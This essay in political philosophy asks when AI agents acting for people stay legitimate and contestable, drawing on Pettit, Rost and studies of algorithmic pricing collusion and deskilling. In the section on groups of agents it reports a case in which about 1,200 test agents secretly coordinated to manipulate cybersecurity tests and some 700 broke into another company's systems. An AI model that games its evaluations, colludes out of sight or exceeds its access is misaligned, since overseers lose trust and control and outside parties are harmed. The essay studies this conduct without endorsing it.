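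Interference without domination is also possible. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, imagines that you spend too much on weekend trips abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell them to return it only at a week's notice. If you beg for it on a Friday, your friend's refusal interferes with you but doesn't dominate you, because it follows your own instructions. Ruth's spending limit works the same way. If her agent refuses to book an £800 hotel she wants, it is following her instructions.

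Pettit's real subject is the state, and the citizens of most states, like Karl, gave no instructions. He argues that a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. Everyone must have equal access to the system of influence and be ready to accept the constraints it imposes. He proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether the control is strong enough. A homeowner who loses money through a planning decision should be able to regard the loss as bad luck, like storm damage, and have no reason to resent it as the result of somebody else's will.

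This theory relies heavily on the power to challenge decisions, which can influence decisions even when few people use it. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares the public to a newspaper editor. An editor sometimes rejects or rewrites an article, but more often writers leave out what they expect the editor to cut. Even an article that runs unchanged is partly the editor's responsibility, because the editor could have stopped it. Similarly, a provider that expects to lose appeals over cancelled seats will probably make its agents ask first, so Karl will benefit from the right to appeal even if he never uses it. A formula that counts only corrected errors leaves out the errors that the prospect of an appeal prevents.

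However, Pettit does not think a right to complain is enough. His sketch of a controlled state also includes competitive elections, independent audits, safeguards against the influence of the rich, and a constitution that is hard to amend. In the 2002 paper, elections help people find policies worth having, while challenges weed out policies that serve only a faction. Karl has no vote on the provider's defaults, so an appeal gives him only part of what Pettit asks for. This is close to the objection that people who can contest a rule still haven't helped write it.

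Pettit's theory also concerns states, which people can't easily leave, whereas a provider's customers can usually go elsewhere. The theory applies better to Karl, who can't avoid other people's agents unless he stops travelling with friends.

### What effective challenge requires

According to Pettit, people can challenge power by argument rather than force only if they have a stock of reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, know what the powerful are doing and how they justify it, and trust that whoever hears the challenge is impartial. AI agents add a problem of timing, because someone who challenges an agent's action after the resulting loss is final can get only compensation.

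| Requirement | For Karl | Effect of agents' speed and number |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reasons | Both sides accept that nobody should take a paid-for seat without good cause. | Little. The reasons are the same for one agent or a million. |
| Knowledge | He can find out what the agent did and on what grounds. | Mixed. Software can log everything, but no person can read it all. |
| A trusted forum | Someone independent hears him. | Complaints may outnumber reviewers. |
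| Time | He can object while the seat is still free. | Severe. The agent can finish before he has heard of it. |

The volume of complaints is the easier problem. If agents made 10 million bookings a day and one in 10,000 led to a complaint, reviewers would receive 1,000 complaints a day. If each reviewer handled ten a day, that would take 100 reviewers, which a large industry could afford.

Adding reviewers can't slow down an agent that gives up a seat in two seconds. In Pettit's analogy, editors publish guidelines so that they don't have to repair every article. Pettit calls the political equivalent "proactive" contestation, and counts many constitutional limits as examples. A ban on removing passengers without their consent works however fast the agent acts, provided that the airline's software enforces it. Effective challenge is therefore possible, but only if it relies mainly on rules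 that people can contest in advance.

### When overseers can't judge the agent

Someone must still be able to tell whether such rules are working. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any person or institution, with a limited role in government. A constitution defines its task, people can suspend or replace the system, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

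Rost applies six tests to this arrangement: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct the system, whether it dominates them, whether its powers stay within bounds, and whether government could survive its failure. It fails four for reasons that better technology would not remove. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, the steady growth of the system's powers and the danger of relying on a single system. Rost argues that the other two need new theory. Nobody has worked out what a public justification would be if the public could not follow it, or what it would mean to contest the decisions of something that far outperforms everyone who might object.

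Whether limits and challenge are enough depends largely on why people can't follow a system's reasoning. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, although its developer kept the method secret. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so an expert could have understood it if the company had disclosed how it worked. Rost calls this kind of secrecy opacity and thinks it can be fixed. Incomprehensibility is worse, because people could see every step and still not follow the reasoning.

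Rost also points out that several checks can fail for the same reason. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor, look at the inflation rate and appoint someone else. Suppose three such checks each miss one serious error in five. Only 0.8% of errors get past all three if the checks fail independently, but 20% do if they all depend on the same overseers' understanding and miss every error those overseers can't understand, even though the institution looks just as well guarded.

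The best reply is that judging a result is often much easier than producing it. A poor chess player can see who won. Karl doesn't need to understand a language model to know that he has lost his seat and that nobody asked him. Rost partly accepts this and suggests restricting very capable systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

This reply doesn't cover everything people may want to delegate. If an agent manages Ruth's pension for thirty years, she will never see how the alternatives would have turned out, and an agent cleverer than her advisers might influence the measures they use to judge it. Rost's objection is therefore weak against agents that book flights but strong against handing over decisions whose results nobody else can check.

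Rost's tests come from democratic theory, and existing institutions get mixed results on them, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability. Rost offers these results as an answer to the suspicion that the tests were rigged so that a system beyond human understanding would fail. It is a good answer, but it does not prove that people must be able to follow the reasoning of those who govern them, and someone who cares only about outcomes would deny that they must.

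### Harm that nobody authorised

An overseer who understands each action may still miss the harm the actions do together. Suppose ten hotels in a seaside town, with no agreement between them, each lawfully instruct a pricing agent to earn as much as possible. The agents learn that when one hotel cuts its price, the others soon follow, so they stop undercutting each other and the price of a room rises from £100 to £115 a night. If 2,000 guests each book a room for one night that weekend, they pay £30,000 extra in total.

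There is good evidence that this can happen. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish rivals that undercut them, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) found that agents built on large language models also settled on high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions could change those prices substantially. Outside the laboratory, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, their margins rose only if both had adopted it.

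A guest's complaint about the £115 room would fail. The hotel would say that it may set its own prices, and competition law usually allows this unless competitors have some kind of agreement.

Giving some people better agents can also harm others, even if nobody does anything wrong. Suppose 200 equally sick patients want 100 appointments, which go to whoever asks first, so each has a one in two chance. Then 50 of them pay £5 each for an agent that books within a second. All 50 get appointments, and the chance for the other 150 falls to one in three. If the other 150 then buy agents too, everyone's chance returns to one in two, but the patients have spent £1,000 in total.

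In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) see this as a general weakness of rights to transparency, contestation and redress. They argue that such rights treat harm as separate wrongs to individuals and so overlook imbalances of power and effects that appear only at scale. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. Their criticism of these rights is more convincing than their description of AI systems as actors. Hotels chose those pricing agents and kept the money, and calling the agents actors in their own right could draw attention away from that.

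Pettit can answer this diagnosis because he counts campaigns and representative groups as contestation, as well as individual appeals. Patients could press the hospital to stop giving appointments to whoever asks first. The hotel guests need a power like that of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which can order changes after a market investigation even if no company has broken the law. Even a perfect system of individual appeals would fix neither problem. People have to contest the overall pattern, and someone with data on the whole market has to notice it first.

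### Losing the skill to supervise

Noticing problems takes skill, and people may lose it if agents do the work for years. For this reason, Mateescu lists preserving human capacities as one of the conditions for legitimate delegation, but the paper's evidence is indirect. It cites a 2025 survey of 666 people by Michael Gerlich, in which those who used AI tools more often scored lower on measures of critical thinking. The survey can't show which caused which, and it did not study delegation to agents.

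Stronger evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI, before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the fall. But the study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of it.

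People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In a randomised experiment published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant did not complete the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a supervisor needs most. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only let it write the code.

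Neither study followed people who delegate whole tasks to agents for years. The doctors in the colonoscopy study still did every examination themselves, so losses from full delegation could be larger.

People don't need to keep practising everything. Most of us manage without knowing how to shoe a horse, and Ruth can judge a holiday without remembering how to read fare rules. Contestation needs some people who can recognise a bad decision, but not everyone has to be an expert. Professions can also deliberately maintain skills. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often after noticing more errors in manual flying.

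The reply works only if someone funds the time for practice. Suppose an official reviews 100 benefit claims a week, taking 5 minutes over each with an agent's help and 25 minutes without it. Reviewing ten of them unaided raises the week's work from 500 minutes to 700, or by 40%. A department under pressure will be tempted to cut those 200 minutes, and nobody knows yet whether one case in ten is enough to maintain the official's skill. If that skill does fade, claimants will still have a right of appeal, but the official hearing it will be able to do little except agree with the agent.

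### Reviews that change nothing

Appeals can fail even when reviewers judge well. In the Robodebt scandal, a tribunal member correctly ruled against the government's method several times, but the government kept using it.

Such a review may be worse than none, because it can make people accept a system that it never changes. In the EU, national parliaments can show a "yellow card" to a proposed law if they think the matter should be left to their own countries. Rost describes the first, in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to strike. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was for lack of political support and not because the parliaments were right. It received two more yellow cards, in 2013 and 2016, and kept both proposals.

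A reviewer who rarely says no may still be very effective, and losing an argument does not prove that the hearing was a sham. From 1979 to 2012, the US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance refused only 11 of almost 34,000 applications. Critics called it a rubber stamp. The presiding judge replied that, over three months in 2013, about a quarter of applications had changed substantially before approval. Pettit's point about editors applies here, since officials may have dropped their worst requests before a judge saw them. The judges may also have been too lenient, and we can't tell which is true from the refusal rate alone.

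A better test is whether the provider's conduct changes after people win appeals. If passengers win 50 appeals over lost seats and the provider's agents drop just as many passengers the following year, the appeals are compensating people but not controlling the provider. An outside body could also submit test cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. A provider that refuses these tests should not get credit for having an appeals process. Passing both would be good evidence that the process is not just for show.

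### If the agent does better than its principal

Some philosophers, called instrumentalists, think this attention to control is misplaced because power is legitimate if it gets good enough results. Joseph Raz's theory of authority is one version, in which legitimacy depends on whether people do better by following an authority than by deciding for themselves. Richard Arneson applies a similar idea to democracy, arguing that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power and that a society should choose whichever system produces the morally best results in the long run. On the instrumentalist view, if an AI agent served everyone better without an appeals process, it would not need one to be legitimate.

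Pettit replies with the case of the benevolent despot. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax that had enraged the American colonists, but declared at the same time that it had full power to make laws binding them. The colonists still objected, because Parliament could bring the tax back whenever it liked. Pettit also considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens might wish. He doubts that the robot could keep up with social change, though that doubt seems less certain now than it did in 2019. His better objection is that people would still need some way to ask whether to keep the robot, or later generations would live under the will of those who installed it.

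An instrumentalist can accept the history and deny that it matters. If Parliament had always governed the colonies superbly, perhaps their only complaint would have been theoretical. But instrumentalists still need a way to know how well an authority governs. Rost notes that Raz's test requires people to judge an authority's record for themselves, and that even a pure instrumentalist needs an independent standard and a way to notice when an institution falls short. Complaints, audits and appeals are some of the main ways to do that, so instrumentalists also have good reason to want them as sources of evidence.

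Obtaining that evidence costs money, and the expense is harder to justify as agents improve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings, of which 20 are wrong and cost somebody £50 each. Giving people a chance to object before each booking costs 50p in delay, or £500 in total. If this catches half of the errors, it saves £500, so the pause breaks even. If a better agent makes only 4 errors, the same pause still costs £500 but saves only £100. Allowing appeals afterwards is still worthwhile, because it costs very little unless somebody appeals. Delay can also do harm that isn't financial, for instance when an agent is trying to find a hospital bed.

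Letting people overrule a more accurate agent can lead to worse decisions. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the agent is right 98% of the time and Ruth 95%, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the agent is right 72% of the time. If Ruth always insists on her own answer, decisions will be right 95% of the time instead of 98%. She would do better to treat a disagreement as a reason to look again, especially if she knows something the agent doesn't.

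Ruth should still be free to insist when the decision is hers. Raz limits his theory to matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. Ruth may prefer to choose her own holiday, even if she chooses badly, and nobody gains a right to stop her because an agent would choose better. The philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that someone should be the boss because they are an expert.

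Better performance therefore justifies fewer interruptions, wider discretion and more deference from users, but not removing Karl's right to object. The agent serves Ruth better than she serves herself, but that record is no evidence of how well it treats Karl. To meet Raz's test for him, someone would have to show separately that he does better at his own aims when other people's agents can rearrange his bookings.

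### What could be added

If limits and challenge leave gaps, the most familiar proposal for filling them is **keeping some decisions human**. Wisconsin's court did this when it let COMPAS inform sentences but not determine them, and required written warnings to judges about the program's weaknesses. Under this approach, a person can still answer for the decision, and people get practice that helps them keep their skills. But it doesn't address aggregate harm, and it becomes a formality once judges routinely follow the program. A court could check for this by comparing how often judges depart from the program's estimates when those are right and when they are wrong.

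**Equal access to good agents** follows fairly directly from Pettit's demand for equally shared influence. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with weaker agents got worse prices without noticing, and the same could happen in a dispute over benefits or rent. Governments could fund a decent agent for people who deal with public services, much as legal aid pays for lawyers. Strict equality would be hard to enforce because the rich can buy better models, so a guaranteed minimum is more realistic. Equal access would not have helped the 200 patients, who ended up with equal agents while the number of appointments stayed the same. The hospital could help them by drawing lots among everyone who applies within a day, so that speed no longer matters.

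Sunset clauses make a permission expire unless someone renews it. The republican tradition has long favoured limited terms of office, and Rome gave its emergency dictators at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Rost attributes such restraint partly to social pressure on the dictator, which software doesn't feel, and observes that modern emergency powers tend to last. Congress gave parts of the Patriot Act an expiry date in 2001 and renewed several of them repeatedly, until three provisions lapsed in 2020.

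A sunset clause works better if renewal depends on evidence. A benefits department might let agents submit claims for two years, and renew the permission only if an independent study found that their claims contained no more errors than those submitted by people. Of the additions, this one best addresses the gradual growth of agents' powers, because whoever wants the arrangement to continue must justify it. It requires someone who can still judge the evidence, and a way to do the work without agents if the permission is not renewed. If the department has dismissed everyone who used to help claimants in person, it will renew the permission regardless of the study's results.

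### Rules for groups of agents

None of these proposals deals with what agents do among themselves. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents were taking OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. They also organised attempts to manipulate the tests, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the tests worked.

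Törnberg concludes that aligning each agent separately is not enough, and proposes seven principles for the institutions in which agents interact. They draw on research into how communities manage shared resources and how scientists correct each other. Törnberg illustrates them with scientific publishing, where agents now write and review papers:

| Principle | Example in science | Main risk or difficulty |
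|---|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews and collusion |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors' decisions are on record, with independent appeals | Established reviewers gain too much power |
| Conflicting functions stay separate | One process judges whether a result is sound, another whether it is important | Harder coordination |
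| Judgements are independent | Reviewers use different models and commit to a view before seeing the others' | Agents that look distinct may share the same errors |
| Criticism leads to correction | Publication is provisional, and replication earns rewards | Pointless or strategic challenges |
| People set the goals | Human-run bodies choose priorities, and agents choose methods | Agents pursue whatever is easy to measure |
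| Rules change with experience | Researchers compare groups of agents under different rules | Agents develop habits that get round the rules |

Several of these principles answer the objection that limits and challenge are not enough. Independent judgement guards against checks that all fail together, so Karl's appeal should not go to a copy of the model that cancelled his seat. Regularly revising the rules addresses harm that nobody foresaw. A town's hotels might use different pricing models and submit to tests of whether their agents keep prices high. Requiring that criticism lead to correction rules out reviews that compensate one passenger but leave the default unchanged.

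Törnberg also insists that identifiable people or organisations be held accountable, since agents can be copied or replaced. Those with authority over agents must in turn answer to the people affected by how they use it. This would give Karl a role he lacks in most technical proposals, but the paper doesn't explain how people like him would carry it out.

The principles are untested proposals. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a non-profit journal for AI researchers that puts five of them into practice, and suggests experiments in which similar groups of agents work under different rules. This is an advantage over human institutions, because nobody can run the same country twice. For example, a provider could give two identical groups of booking agents different rules about companions' seats and count the passengers they drop. As Törnberg acknowledges, such experiments can show whether agents keep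 to the objectives they were given, but not whether those objectives are legitimate. The provider would learn which rule protects more seats, but not how much inconvenience to Ruth each of those seats is worth, and the result would not give it the right to decide that for Karl.
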